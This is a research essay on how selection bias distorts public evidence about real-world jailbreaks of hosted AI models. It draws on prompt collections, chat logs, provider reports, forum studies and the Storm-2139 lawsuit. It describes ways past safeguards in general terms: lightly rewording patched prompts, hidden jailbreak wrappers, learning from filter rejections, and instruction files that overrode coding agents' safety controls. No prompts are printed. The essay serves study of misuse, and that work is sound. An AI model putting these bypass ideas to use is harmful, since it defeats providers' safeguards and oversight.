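# Selection bias and limited visibility in evidence about real-world jailbreak methods

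## What the evidence should show and how selection distorts it

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards would otherwise refuse. Most public debate about jailbreaks concerns hosted models, which run on the servers of their provider or a cloud company and which people use through an app or programming interface. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are the best known. Providers train these models to decline certain requests, run classifiers that label inputs or outputs as permitted or forbidden, and suspend accounts that break their rules. People have traded ways around these safeguards since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

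An attack route is the general way a jailbreaker works. Some people copy a prompt posted online, some use a private prompt that they keep to themselves or share with a few others, and some run an automated search, in which a program tries one wording after another until one works. How common each route is matters to anyone building defences, because a filter that recognises known prompts will stop many copied prompts but do little against a prompt that no defender has seen.

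Nobody outside the providers sees most of the traffic, and the cases that become public are not a random sample of it. Selection bias occurs when a case's chance of entering a source depends on what a researcher wants to measure. If copied prompts are easier to spot than private ones, a count of spotted jailbreaks will make copying look more common than it is.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, formally defines a jailbreak. The attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a different prompt. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge compares the response with the original request, not the rewritten one, because the rewriting may have disguised what the attacker wanted.

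The condition about refusal matters a lot, because misuse that a model doesn't refuse never appears in jailbreak data. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested six models on questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, with every question also asked without a jailbreak as a control. In that control, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the time on average and GPT-4 answered 44%. These are models from 2023, and the areas ranged from malware to legal opinions and political lobbying, which the models refused much less often.

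### Working, being in use and doing harm

Writers on jailbreaks often confuse three separate questions: which routes work, which routes people use, and which routes cause harm. A route's success rate, its successes divided by its attempts, measures how well it works. Its share of attempts across all routes measures how much people use it. Harm depends on what somebody does with the answer afterwards.

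The most widely used jailbreak prompt can be the least effective. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations from people who accepted free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting the researchers record them. It lists the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in these conversations and notes that many of the jailbreak prompts in the logs were exact copies of texts circulating online. Of the seven, the original "Do Anything Now" had the most users and the lowest success rate, 15.83%, while the prompt with the fewest users had the highest, 71.16%.

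Those percentages also depend on how each study judged success. Zhao and colleagues counted a success whenever either of two classifiers flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic, whereas Shen and colleagues required the reply to answer the forbidden question. A toxicity classifier might miss calm, accurate instructions, so 15.83% may understate the success rate of a prompt that people used for all sorts of requests. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) also cites earlier studies in which apologetic phrasing skewed automated judges' preferences by up to 98%, and in which the style of a response shifted their false-negative rates by up to 0.24.

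The link to harm is even less direct. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, ran covert tests on four platforms and got usable attack-planning information from each in under 12 hours, as MeriTalk reported in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators judged the plans largely viable, but they had also used outside sources and their own experience, and GAO added that whether a real attack succeeded would depend on circumstances beyond what the platforms supplied. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions a plan that put roads in the wrong place. The tests are good evidence that the safeguards can fail, but they don't show how often people try to get around them, and they are only indirect evidence of harm.

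### The kinds of evidence, and the steps a case must pass

Five kinds of evidence feed the public picture:

- Posted prompts are jailbreak prompts that researchers find on forums, chat servers and prompt-sharing sites, and Shen and colleagues' collection holds 1,405 of them.
- Conversation logs, such as the ones Zhao and colleagues released, are transcripts of what people typed and what the model replied.
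- Provider reports are a company's own accounts of misuse it found and stopped, such as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which the company warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse".
- Commissioned tests are exercises in which a sponsor sets people to attack a model, as GAO did.
- Criminal investigations turn up chat records from a suspect's account, as in the Brazilian case in Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son’s Murder using ChatGPT*, where police claim the suspect reworded his questions to get round ChatGPT's restrictions.

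A case of real misuse, as opposed to a staged test, becomes public only after five steps: attempt, success, detection or sharing, collection, and publication. It can drop out at any of them.

For a jailbreak method to be seen working in the real world, someone has to try it and succeed, and then either tell someone or be noticed by the provider. Police files can also depend on the provider noticing, so they are less independent than they look. Investigators say the Brazilian inquiry began when OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information on. A Florida prosecution began the same way, according to Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend*. Cases that start this way leave out the jailbreaks that the provider fails to detect.

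Next, someone has to collect the case, and every collector draws from a sampling frame, the list of places, accounts or records that a study covers. WildChat's frame was the users of a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that the chatbot needed no login and had looser rate limits than an ordinary account, which may have attracted people who wanted to push the model towards prohibited content. A log like this could easily overstate how much jailbreaking goes on among ordinary users.

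Publication removes more of the evidence. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They describe these as a subset of the accounts banned that year, chosen because they left enough detail to classify. Some reports are never published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, relaying reporting by WIRED, describes one such report, on a US government exercise in October 2024 in which participants found 139 new ways past the safeguards of several AI systems.

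Evidence from a case can also be incomplete. In the Brazilian investigation, OpenAI gave police the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and without the replies outsiders cannot tell whether the rewording worked. The suspect denies any intent to harm, and prosecutors had filed no formal charges when he left custody in August.

### The visibility formula

Visibility is the probability that a given use of an attack route ends up recorded in a given source. Write pᵣ for the true share of route r among successful jailbreaks, and vᵣ for its visibility. Then, on average:

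observed share of route r = pᵣvᵣ ÷ Σₖ pₖvₖ

where the sum runs over all the routes k. The derivation is short. Out of N successful jailbreaks, N·pᵣ use route r, and the source records N·pᵣ·vᵣ of those. Dividing by the total number of recorded cases gives the formula, and N cancels.

Suppose people carry out 1,000 successful jailbreaks in some period, and a source records 20% of those that use copied public prompts, 2% of those that use private prompts and 1% of those that use automated search. These numbers are invented.

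| Route | Successful jailbreaks | Visibility | Cases in the source | True share | Share in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied public prompts | 600 | 20% | 120 | 60% | 94% |
| Private prompts | 300 | 2% | 6 | 30% | 5% |
| Automated search | 100 | 1% | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| All routes | 1,000 | 12.7% on average | 127 | 100% | 100% |

The source misses 873 of the 1,000 cases, but that alone would not distort the shares. If it had caught 12.7% of the cases from every route, it would have reported 60%, 30% and 10%, give or take sampling noise. The distortion comes entirely from differences in visibility between routes. A route's reported share is too high when its visibility is above the average across all cases, and too low when it is below.

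A larger dataset would not correct this bias, because N cancels. Ten times as many jailbreaks would give 1,200, 60 and 10 recorded cases, and copied prompts would still make up 94% of them, but the larger sample would make that wrong figure look more precise.

Smaller differences at individual steps can produce a tenfold gap in visibility between public and private prompts, because visibility is the chance of detection or sharing, times the chance of collection, times the chance of publication. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that those chances are 50%, 50% and 80% for a copied prompt, which multiply to 20%, and 10%, 25% and 80% for a private prompt, which multiply to 2%. The gap then comes from a fivefold difference in detection or sharing and a twofold difference in collection.

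The same 127 cases could also come from a very different set of jailbreaks. If private prompts had a visibility of 0.2% and automated search 0.1%, their 6 and 1 recorded cases would represent 3,000 and 1,000 real ones, and copied prompts would account for 600 of 4,600 jailbreaks, or 13%. We can't distinguish the two sets using the source alone. Estimating the true share of copied prompts requires outside information about the visibilities, and rough limits on them would only give bounds on that share.

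Selection also distorts trends, because visibility changes over time. Guru and colleagues scored each of their 832 accounts for risk and found that the share at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. By the formula, detection would explain the whole rise, with no change in who was misusing Claude, if riskier accounts had become about two and a half times more likely to enter the dataset relative to low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues also point to growth in techniques that attackers use once inside a network, which fits a real shift. But better detection of those techniques would raise the same numbers, so the published figures aren't enough to tell how much of the rise is real.

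### What a source counts

The formula assumes that each use of a route is counted as one case, but hardly any public source counts that way. Collections of posted prompts count distinct texts, so a prompt that people have copied 10,000 times may appear once. Provider studies usually count accounts, and an account may represent one request or months of work.

A large number in a provider study may not be a count of uses. Guru and colleagues report 13,873 observed actions, which they extracted from a written summary of each account's activity. That is about 17 per account, close to the reported median of 16 distinct techniques per account, so an account that used a technique a thousand times probably added only one to the total. The actions also follow a standard catalogue of cyberattack techniques, so they describe what people did with Claude but not how they got past its refusals.

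Readers can easily lose track of what a number counts when other papers repeat it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) describes the collection by Shen and colleagues as 1,405 "real-world jailbreak attempts", but each item is a text that somebody posted or stored. The collection does not record how many people tried each text, or how often.

WildChat is unusual in allowing a comparison, because Zhao and colleagues report both users and uses for each of their seven prompts. The table compares the most used prompt with "Do Anything Now". Its last row multiplies uses by success rate.

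| Unit of count | Most heavily used prompt | "Do Anything Now" |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct texts | 1 | 1 |
| Users | 211 | 531 |
| Uses | 3,903 | 2,337 |
| Successful uses | about 2,410 | about 370 |

The two prompts tie when counted by text. "Do Anything Now" has more than twice as many users as the other prompt, but less than a sixth as many successful uses. A study could report any of these counts as a prompt's popularity without making an arithmetic error.

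Counts of users and uses also have weaknesses. WildChat identifies users by scrambled IP address, and Zhao and colleagues saw some addresses change in the middle of a conversation. For this reason, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a reanalysis of a later, larger release of the dataset, treats its results about individual users with caution. It also traces huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period to bulk traffic, in which many prompts share an identical template. Those prompts were for ordinary tasks such as translation, but anyone running a jailbreak from a script would inflate a count of uses in the same way.

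In the three-route example, high visibility inflated the share of copied prompts. Counting distinct texts instead of cases lowers that share, because copying produces duplicates. If the 120 recorded cases of copied prompts came from ten distinct texts and the other seven cases were all different, merging duplicates would leave 17 items. Copied prompts would make up 59% of them, almost exactly the true 60%, but only by luck. If the 120 cases came from three texts, the share would drop to 30%, and private prompts would look like the most common route.

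## What attackers share and what they keep to themselves

Someone who has found a working jailbreak can post it, pass it to a few friends, sell it or keep quiet. This decision is the one step between an attempt and a published case that the attacker controls, and people have good reasons both to share a jailbreak and to keep it private.

### Why people post

The best evidence on motives comes from the attackers most willing to talk. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Most did it in their own time, for fun or out of curiosity. Many also mentioned the credit they got online, and one recalled a comic prompt that 100,000 people had seen. One wanted to be hired to do it. Another wanted the public to see that AI companies did not have their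 models under control, which is about the closest the interviews come to an ideological motive.

Posting also brings help from other people. Participants described group chats in which one person posted something odd and the others tried variations on it. Shen and colleagues noticed that the comments under posted prompts were often about whether the prompt worked, so people who post get their prompts tested by others.

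Sellers have to post something so that customers can find them. Sophos collected adverts for AI-enabled criminal tools from English-language marketplaces but did not check the sellers' claims. The adverts show that somebody hopes to sell these tools, but they are much weaker evidence that the tools work.

We can't tell from the interviews how many people keep their methods to themselves. Inie and colleagues first approached the most active participants in online discussions and demonstrations, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. Their definition of the activity also required open sharing and an absence of malice, so it excluded anyone who hid a method for criminal use. They acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They stopped after 28 interviews because new ones were adding little, but that only means they had heard most of what this openly sharing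 group had to say.

Even among these people, most had no system for tracking their prompts or the models' replies, and several said they wished they had one. Some methods therefore disappear without anyone hiding them. The professionals in the group also had an invitation-only Slack workspace for people whose job is attacking models to find weaknesses.

### Why people hide

A public method may stop working sooner than a private one. Inie and colleagues watched techniques fail from week to week during their study, which they attribute partly to the community's openness, since developers could read the same posts. Shen and colleagues found that after an update to ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the posted prompts they tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time. They had no unposted prompts to compare, and the update may have weakened those just as much, so we don't know how much publication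 contributed to the failures.

Patching also hinders some attackers less than others. When Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate on the updated model rose from 48% to 86%. Someone who can reword a prompt loses little when a provider blocks one version, while someone who can only copy prompts has to wait for the next post. The most skilled attackers should therefore fear patching least, at least while light rewording still works. That result is from 2023, and defences have changed since.

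Attackers also keep jailbreaks secret so they can sell them, since buyers have little reason to pay for a prompt that is free on Reddit. ReliaQuest, a security company, describes an underground market that includes jailbreak prompts for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. Rapid7 (2026) lists packs of prompts and "jailbreak wrappers", which add a jailbreak to whatever the customer types. A wrapper hides the method even from its users, so thousands of customers could rely on the same prompt without seeing it.

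The third reason attackers keep methods to themselves is the risk of being identified. A post can lead a provider to the account that tested the method, and in serious cases it can lead the police to the account's owner.

Shen and colleagues have the most direct evidence of people trying to keep a method quiet. Their collection, which ended in December 2023, included posts from Discord, a chat service divided into servers that people join by invitation link. They grouped similar prompts into families and tracked when each family reached a new platform. One family, which they called "Anarchy", took 109 days to get from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. In the accompanying comments, users explicitly asked others not to spread the prompts to public platforms, to avoid detection.

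On average, jailbreaks appeared on websites 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. The Anarchy family was recorded over 159 days, but a researcher who watched only Reddit and the websites would have seen nothing for the first 109.

This is one family, and Shen and colleagues say only that the delay "may be intentional". The prompts may instead have spread slowly because few outsiders wanted them. They did eventually spread, and the researchers could read them all along because the servers were listed in a public directory. If a more careful group kept its prompts off listed servers altogether, the data would include neither its methods nor its requests for secrecy.

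### Which methods reach the public

A simple inequality shows which methods people will tend to post. Let u be what a method is worth to its owner per day of use, H the number of days it would keep working if hidden, and P the number of days it would keep working once posted. Let R be the extra risk of a ban or prosecution, and B the benefit of posting, such as status or customers, both in the same units as u. Posting costs the owner the lost days of use plus the extra risk, so the owner gains by posting when:

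B > u(H − P) + R

Suppose a fraudster has a method worth $10 a day that would work for 100 days if kept secret and 30 if posted. The fraudster values the status gained by posting at $200 and counts the extra risk as a $50 loss. (These numbers are invented, and few people would put a price on status.) Posting would cost 10 × 70 + 50 = $750, which is more than $200, so the fraudster keeps quiet. A hobbyist who faces the same risk and benefit but values the method at $1 a day would lose 1 × 70 + 50 = $120, and so posts it.

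Sixty days later, the fraudster's method has 40 days left if it stays hidden and 30 if posted. Posting now costs 10 × 10 + 50 = $150, which is less than the $200 benefit, so the fraudster posts it. Some posted prompts are therefore old private prompts near the end of their useful life. A researcher who dates such a method by its first public appearance would date it too late, and might mistake a criminal's old method for a hobbyist's new discovery.

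The methods that reach the public are mostly ones that are worth little to their owners, or soon will be. Copied jailbreaks are over-represented in the evidence because they are easier to spot. Private prompts that bring in money tend to be missing from it. Criminals' use of automated search also tends to be missing, because a program that finds a new wording for every request produces no single text worth sharing. Academic researchers publish search programs, but their papers give little information about how often anyone uses one on a hosted model for a real purpose.

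A method can also drop out of view after people have posted it. Of the 131 families that Shen and colleagues identified, 91% contained fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average. The researchers suggest that prompts that work spread and the rest soon disappear. That is probably true of most prompts, but the public record would look the same if a few users found that a prompt worked and moved it to a private chat.

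### The paid market

*Malla* (2024), short for malicious services built on language models, was the first large study of the paid market to examine sellers' own listings. It collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, using 145 search terms related to language models. It identified 14 services and obtained samples of nine.

The study could find only sellers whose advertisements matched a search term, so it missed any who deal only with known customers. It also has no samples from five of the services it did find. A service may also involve no jailbreak. One of the 14, FreedomGPT, by its own description ran on an "uncensored" model, which has no refusals to get past. Counting such services as jailbreak sellers would overstate the trade in methods for bypassing hosted models' safeguards.

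More recent research suggests that branded criminal chatbots were never the main way criminals used AI. ReliaQuest found that criminals are putting less effort into dedicated models and more into manipulating mainstream ones or switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminals weaponize jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes services that run on Grok and Mixtral, two ordinary models, with altered system prompts. Similar products often sell for €60 to €100 a month, and private setups for up to €5,000. The higher price covers a whole setup, not just secrecy.

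Forum monitoring gives a broader picture, but changes in what people discuss can be hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) covers a study by the security company Bitsight of thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Jailbreaking was the most discussed AI topic, and discussion of it grew by roughly three-quarters over the period. That could mean that jailbreaking increased, or that old prompts had stopped working and more people were asking for new ones.

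Bitsight also compared the AI figures with mentions of ordinary crime terms on the same forums. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, probably in part because of takedowns and moves to closed channels. If mentions can fall that much without a similar fall in ransomware attacks, talk about jailbreaks is a poor measure of how much jailbreaking goes on.

The same study found skilled forum members moving to open-weight models, where no provider checks requests or bans accounts. Some of them no longer need jailbreaks, so they have left the population that studies of hosted models try to measure. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, which covers the first half of 2026, describes a related change: individual criminals increasingly run automated tools on their own machines and rely less on public underground networks for specialised help. A fall in forum posts could therefore mean that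 people had quit, gone private or changed models, and the posts alone won't show which.

Outsiders can check very little of this. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) warns at the outset that the company cannot always verify its information independently. Security companies also sell protection against the threats they describe. Their reports are better evidence of what kinds of product exist than of how many people use them.

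### What the Storm-2139 case revealed

Court papers come from a different process, in which a company spends money to identify particular people. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was generating prohibited content with stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify its paying customers to a programming interface. Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in Virginia that December, and in February 2025 it named four, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It calls the network Storm-2139.

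Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made images with them. Many of these were sexual images of celebrities, made without consent. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the network made thousands of harmful images. It also alleges that the software showed when Microsoft's filter had rejected a prompt, and that this helped the group learn how to get past the filter.

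These are allegations in a civil suit. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's own operations, records a court order and the seizure of domains for this case, but no arrests or judgment. It mentions arrests or prison sentences in two other cases.

Part of the operation had been public from the start. According to Microsoft, the group offered its image tool on an open web page and kept code in public repositories. The investigation revealed what the group had reason to hide, including the source of its access, the identities behind the aliases, and how the work was divided. The group had published whatever attracted users and hidden whatever would stop working or lead to arrests if it became known. Because the same developers did both, researchers can't sort people into those who share and those who don't.

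The complaint also shows that customers may not want a jailbreak. It describes seven end users, and Microsoft alleges that four of them made harmful images. The other three got unlawful access but did not appear to generate anything that broke its rules. These seven can't be used to estimate a proportion, because they are too few and Microsoft chose them. An email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one relay server in this trade had more than 3,500 users. If that is roughly right, the seven equal about 0.2% of that server's users, but the sender was trying to get others into trouble.

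After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, that email was one of several in which suspected members blamed each other to Microsoft's lawyers. The lawsuit had given people who had been safer keeping quiet a reason to talk. A collection of forum posts would not have included these messages.

The public still can't see the jailbreaks, because Microsoft left the prompts and images out of its filings to stop them from circulating. We know a good deal about the network's business but almost nothing about whether its users copied public prompts, wrote their own or ran automated searches, so we can't estimate how common each route was.

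### Resold access since 2025

Storm-2139 now looks like an early example of a much larger trade. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) cites Google's threat researchers, who found that some criminals break into companies and others resell the access to subscribers. One service charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. A supplier to that service used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

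LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, mentions discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers also promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account, which removes much of the buyer's fear of a ban. The offer probably doesn't make buyers more likely to share their prompts, because a prompt can still stop working once it is public.

Researchers found some of this trade without relying on forum posts. Pillar Security set up decoy servers that recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. The company traced part of the activity to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% off. Decoys record attackers whether or not they post on forums, but only those looking for exposed servers, so this evidence has its own selection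 bias.

Resale makes account counts hard to interpret. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from May 2026, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which one compromised account received nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Many seemed to come from a reseller's customers, so one account represented many people. Resale can also spread one person's attempts across many accounts, none of which looks unusual. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* reports that the security company Sysdig found relay servers using dozens or even hundreds of stolen credentials to keep each victim's bill low.

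The evidence inside these networks may also be shrinking. Microsoft alleges that the Storm-2139 relay logged its users' prompts. Sysdig found that newer versions of this type of software no longer logged prompts, so investigators who seized a relay running one might find no prompts on it.

Victims don't always notice an attack either. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes how thieves used an API key belonging to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for three weeks in 2026. METR often runs huge numbers of requests, so the extra traffic didn't stand out. The public knows about the theft because METR chose to disclose it.

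As with Storm-2139, much of this use may involve no jailbreaking, so the number of stolen accounts would be a poor estimate of the number of jailbreaks. Sysdig describes customers who made sexual images and malicious scripts, but also school essays, and some in Russia, Iran and China who were getting around national bans on ChatGPT.

### Do skilled attackers rarely share?

Check Point Research (2026) highlights cases in which attackers controlled coding agents with structured instruction files, some of which overrode the agents' safety controls. Unstructured prompting still dominated the forums, so the forums were clearly a poor guide to the methods in those cases. This contrast gives some support to the idea that skilled attackers keep their methods private and only amateurs post, but it doesn't show that skilled forum members are holding back. Investigators choose cases that became serious,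 and the people in them may never have been forum members.

Bitsight's account of how AI abuse developed begins with copy-and-paste jailbreaks and private distribution channels. This suggests that some people shared jailbreaks privately from early on, but the account doesn't show how common this was.

Shen and colleagues infer that amateurs do most of the sharing, because 632 of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts did so only once. I don't think that inference holds, since post counts measure willingness to post. Someone who has twenty working prompts but posts only one would be among the 632, and one person may have several accounts.

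Some people who share jailbreaks publicly are clearly not one-off amateurs. Inie and colleagues describe a few "superusers" whose public collections of jailbreaks became a resource even for model developers. In Shen and colleagues' data, 28 accounts kept producing jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active one refined and shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers. This persistence doesn't prove skill.

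We can't tell what fraction of skilled attackers share their methods, because we don't know how many skilled attackers there are. If those 28 accounts belonged to 28 different skilled attackers, then 80% shared if there were 35 in total, but 1% did if there were 2,800. The forums would look the same in both cases, because researchers find only the people who post there.

To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to find a group of skilled attackers without relying on what they had shared, then check how many of their methods had become public. The leaks so far don't provide such a group. A breach of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot, exposed about 19,000 users' emails, payment data and subscription tiers, according to Help Net Security's article on Bitsight's study. But these users were customers, who may have no skill at all, and the breach as described didn't include their prompts.

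A provider could use its own logs to test whether skilled attackers share their methods. It would take the prompts that got past its safeguards, remove those that matched text already public, and count how many of the rest later appeared in public collections. The follow-up would need to be long enough. The Anarchy family took 142 days to reach Reddit, so a three-month follow-up would have counted it as hidden. If most of the new methods eventually appeared, skilled attackers would seem to share them, but late. If hardly any did, either attackers hide their methods or the collections don't cover the places where they share them. The provider could check the second explanation by also searching closed groups.

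Even this test would be biased towards attackers who share their prompts, because a provider can only test the prompts it has noticed, and people who post are easier to notice. Prompts collected from decoy servers or seized relays would avoid part of that problem. Interviews with bug bounty participants might also help, but some programmes' terms may restrict what participants can publish, and their silence would then be weak evidence of what they would otherwise choose.

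## How researchers collect posted prompts, and what that leaves out

Forums are the easiest part of the jailbreak trade for outsiders to read, and much of what outsiders know about posted prompts comes from one collection, which Shen and colleagues built for *Do Anything Now*. It covers December 2022 to December 2023 and draws on 14 sources. The researchers extracted 15,140 prompts and classified 1,405 (about 9%) as jailbreaks. They also documented their rules for each step, so readers can work out what each rule removed.

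| Platform | Sources | Posts searched | Prompts extracted | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 | 168,687 | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 6 | 1,246 | 1,106 | 469 |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 3 | – | 12,763 | 509 |
| Earlier datasets | 2 | – | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 169,933 | 15,140 | 1,405 |

The jailbreak counts for the separate sources add up to the total of 1,405, so either no jailbreak appeared word for word in two sources or the total counts some texts twice. The counts of accounts that posted jailbreaks add up to 838, but only 803 of these are different accounts, because some people posted in several places.

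### Where the researchers looked

Shen and colleagues ranked subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, based on posts that contained the word "ChatGPT", and kept r/ChatGPT, r/ChatGPTPromptGenius and r/ChatGPTJailbreak. A forum about Claude or Google's Bard would have ranked low.

For Discord, the researchers searched a public directory for the same keyword, inspected the 20 servers with the most members, and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts. This method leaves out small servers, unlisted servers, and posts outside the prompt channels of the six servers. The group that asked others not to spread its prompts is in the data only because its server was listed and large enough.

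Discord supplied a third of the jailbreaks from less than 1% of the posts. The number of jailbreaks per post can't be compared between Reddit and Discord, because the researchers read whole subreddits but only the prompt channels on Discord. Still, one Discord server supplied 214 jailbreaks, more than r/ChatGPT, which had 2.3 million members, so adding or losing a single server could change the collection a lot.

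The three websites were FlowGPT, AIPRM and JailbreakChat, where people upload prompts for others to use. None of the 14 sources is a Chinese, Russian or cybercrime forum. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found that talk of custom criminal chatbots had declined since early 2024 and that discussion of jailbreaking mainstream models had largely replaced it. One poster it quotes claimed that anyone could match or beat such a chatbot by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT. If that is typical, criminals and hobbyists use many of the same prompts, and the missing forums matter less than they seem to. But the study also found that much of the forum talk was speculation about the future of AI crime, which is weak evidence of what members do.

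The keyword also limited what the collection can show about which models the prompts targeted. Shen and colleagues report that 90% of jailbreak prompts were for GPT-3.5 and 3% for GPT-4, but those figures come only from FlowGPT, because it made uploaders choose a model. The study included most of the other sources because they were about ChatGPT, so they couldn't have given a fair comparison between companies.

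### What counted as a jailbreak

Shen and colleagues took posts from r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTPromptGenius if the poster had given them the flair, or label, "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas". They treated every post in r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a candidate. A program then extracted the prompts by looking for each forum's standard layout, such as a table, and two of the researchers checked the results.

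The 163,549 posts in r/ChatGPT yielded 176 prompts, about one for every 930 posts. Even r/ChatGPTJailbreak yielded 225 prompts from 1,602 posts. Many of the remaining posts were probably questions, news or complaints, but the extraction rules would also have missed a prompt in an unusual layout, a reply or a screenshot. On AIPRM, a prompt counted as a jailbreak only if the word "jailbreak" appeared in its title, description or text, so this rule would miss prompts from people who left the word out to avoid moderators.

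These rules make the 9% figure useless as an estimate of how common jailbreaks are among shared prompts. The researchers took no ordinary prompts from r/ChatGPT, so all the prompts from there are jailbreaks, compared with 0.6% of those from AIPRM. The overall figure depends mainly on how many ordinary prompts the two big websites added.

Shen and colleagues checked the labels on 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. Three people judged each prompt, and their agreement with one another was very high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is perfect). The researchers don't report how often the three agreed with the users' tags, which a reader would need to know to judge the labels.

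Even if none of the 200 ordinary prompts checked had been a jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence, because the upper limit for a sample of n cases with none found is about 3 ÷ n. At that rate, the 13,735 ordinary prompts would include about 206 untagged jailbreaks, which would add 15% to the jailbreak collection. This limit covers only the prompts that the researchers extracted, not the untagged posts they never looked at.

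In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) rechecked the labels so they could train a jailbreak detector on the data. Removing duplicates from the 3,219 entries labeled as jailbreaks left 2,674, of which they confirmed about 900 as universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that people can combine with any forbidden request. The largest group they excluded was 1,036 FlowGPT prompts, which they describe as role-play scenarios, often long stories meant to draw explicit content from poorly safeguarded models.

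A prompt that gets a model to write a single explicit story it would otherwise refuse is a jailbreak, even though nobody can reuse it for something else, so it would be wrong to conclude that two-thirds of the labels were mistakes. Piet and colleagues began with more than twice as many entries as the 1,405 in the original paper and don't explain the difference in their account of the cleaning, so their proportions may not apply to the smaller set.

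Their result does cast doubt on a trend that Shen and colleagues reported, though. Reddit and Discord had supplied most jailbreak prompts for months, but websites supplied more than 75% of them from September 2023 onwards. Shen and colleagues interpreted this as a change in users' habits. FlowGPT supplied 405 of the 509 website jailbreaks. If many of those were single-purpose role-play, the apparent migration may partly reflect different people writing a different kind of prompt.

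The list of sources could also have produced the trend. Three of the six Discord servers have no prompts after September 2023, and one of those has none after April. The researchers picked the servers before they began collecting, and they don't describe adding others. If members had moved to a new server or one outside the directory, the data would show the same decline on Discord.

Researchers collect single prompts, so they also miss long conversations. Someone who gets a forbidden answer over twenty messages, each harmless by itself, has no single prompt to post on a forum. Piet and colleagues also limited their study to jailbreaks that work in one message, partly because datasets of them are easier to find. They focused on universal prompts because, they say, most jailbreaks seen so far are of that type. That may be true, but people have mostly seen jailbreaks on websites for sharing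 reusable prompts.

### Who posts

The collection links 803 accounts to jailbreak prompts. It has no account names for JailbreakChat, so this count leaves out whoever posted the 79 prompts from that site. Of the 803 accounts, 78.7% shared a jailbreak only once.

Roughly four in five jailbreak posters posted only once, which is about what one would expect from Reddit users in general. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counted the posts of 89,346 users of the largest ChatGPT forum. The median was one post, and two posts were enough to put a user in the top fifth. This count differs in scope, since it covers every kind of post and only one forum. But if roughly four in five of all posters post only once, the same rate among jailbreak posters doesn't show that they behave differently from other users.

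The 28 accounts that stayed active for more than 100 days shared an average of nine jailbreak prompts each, or about 250 in total. They were 3.5% of the accounts and supplied about 18% of the collection. Twenty-eight is probably an undercount, because an account that began posting in October 2023 couldn't have reached 100 days before the collection ended.

### Prompts that lasted long enough to describe

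Shen and colleagues call their 131 families of prompts "jailbreak communities", and the name has caused some confusion. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) refers to "131 jailbreak communities" across platforms such as Reddit and Discord, which a reader could easily take to mean 131 groups of people.

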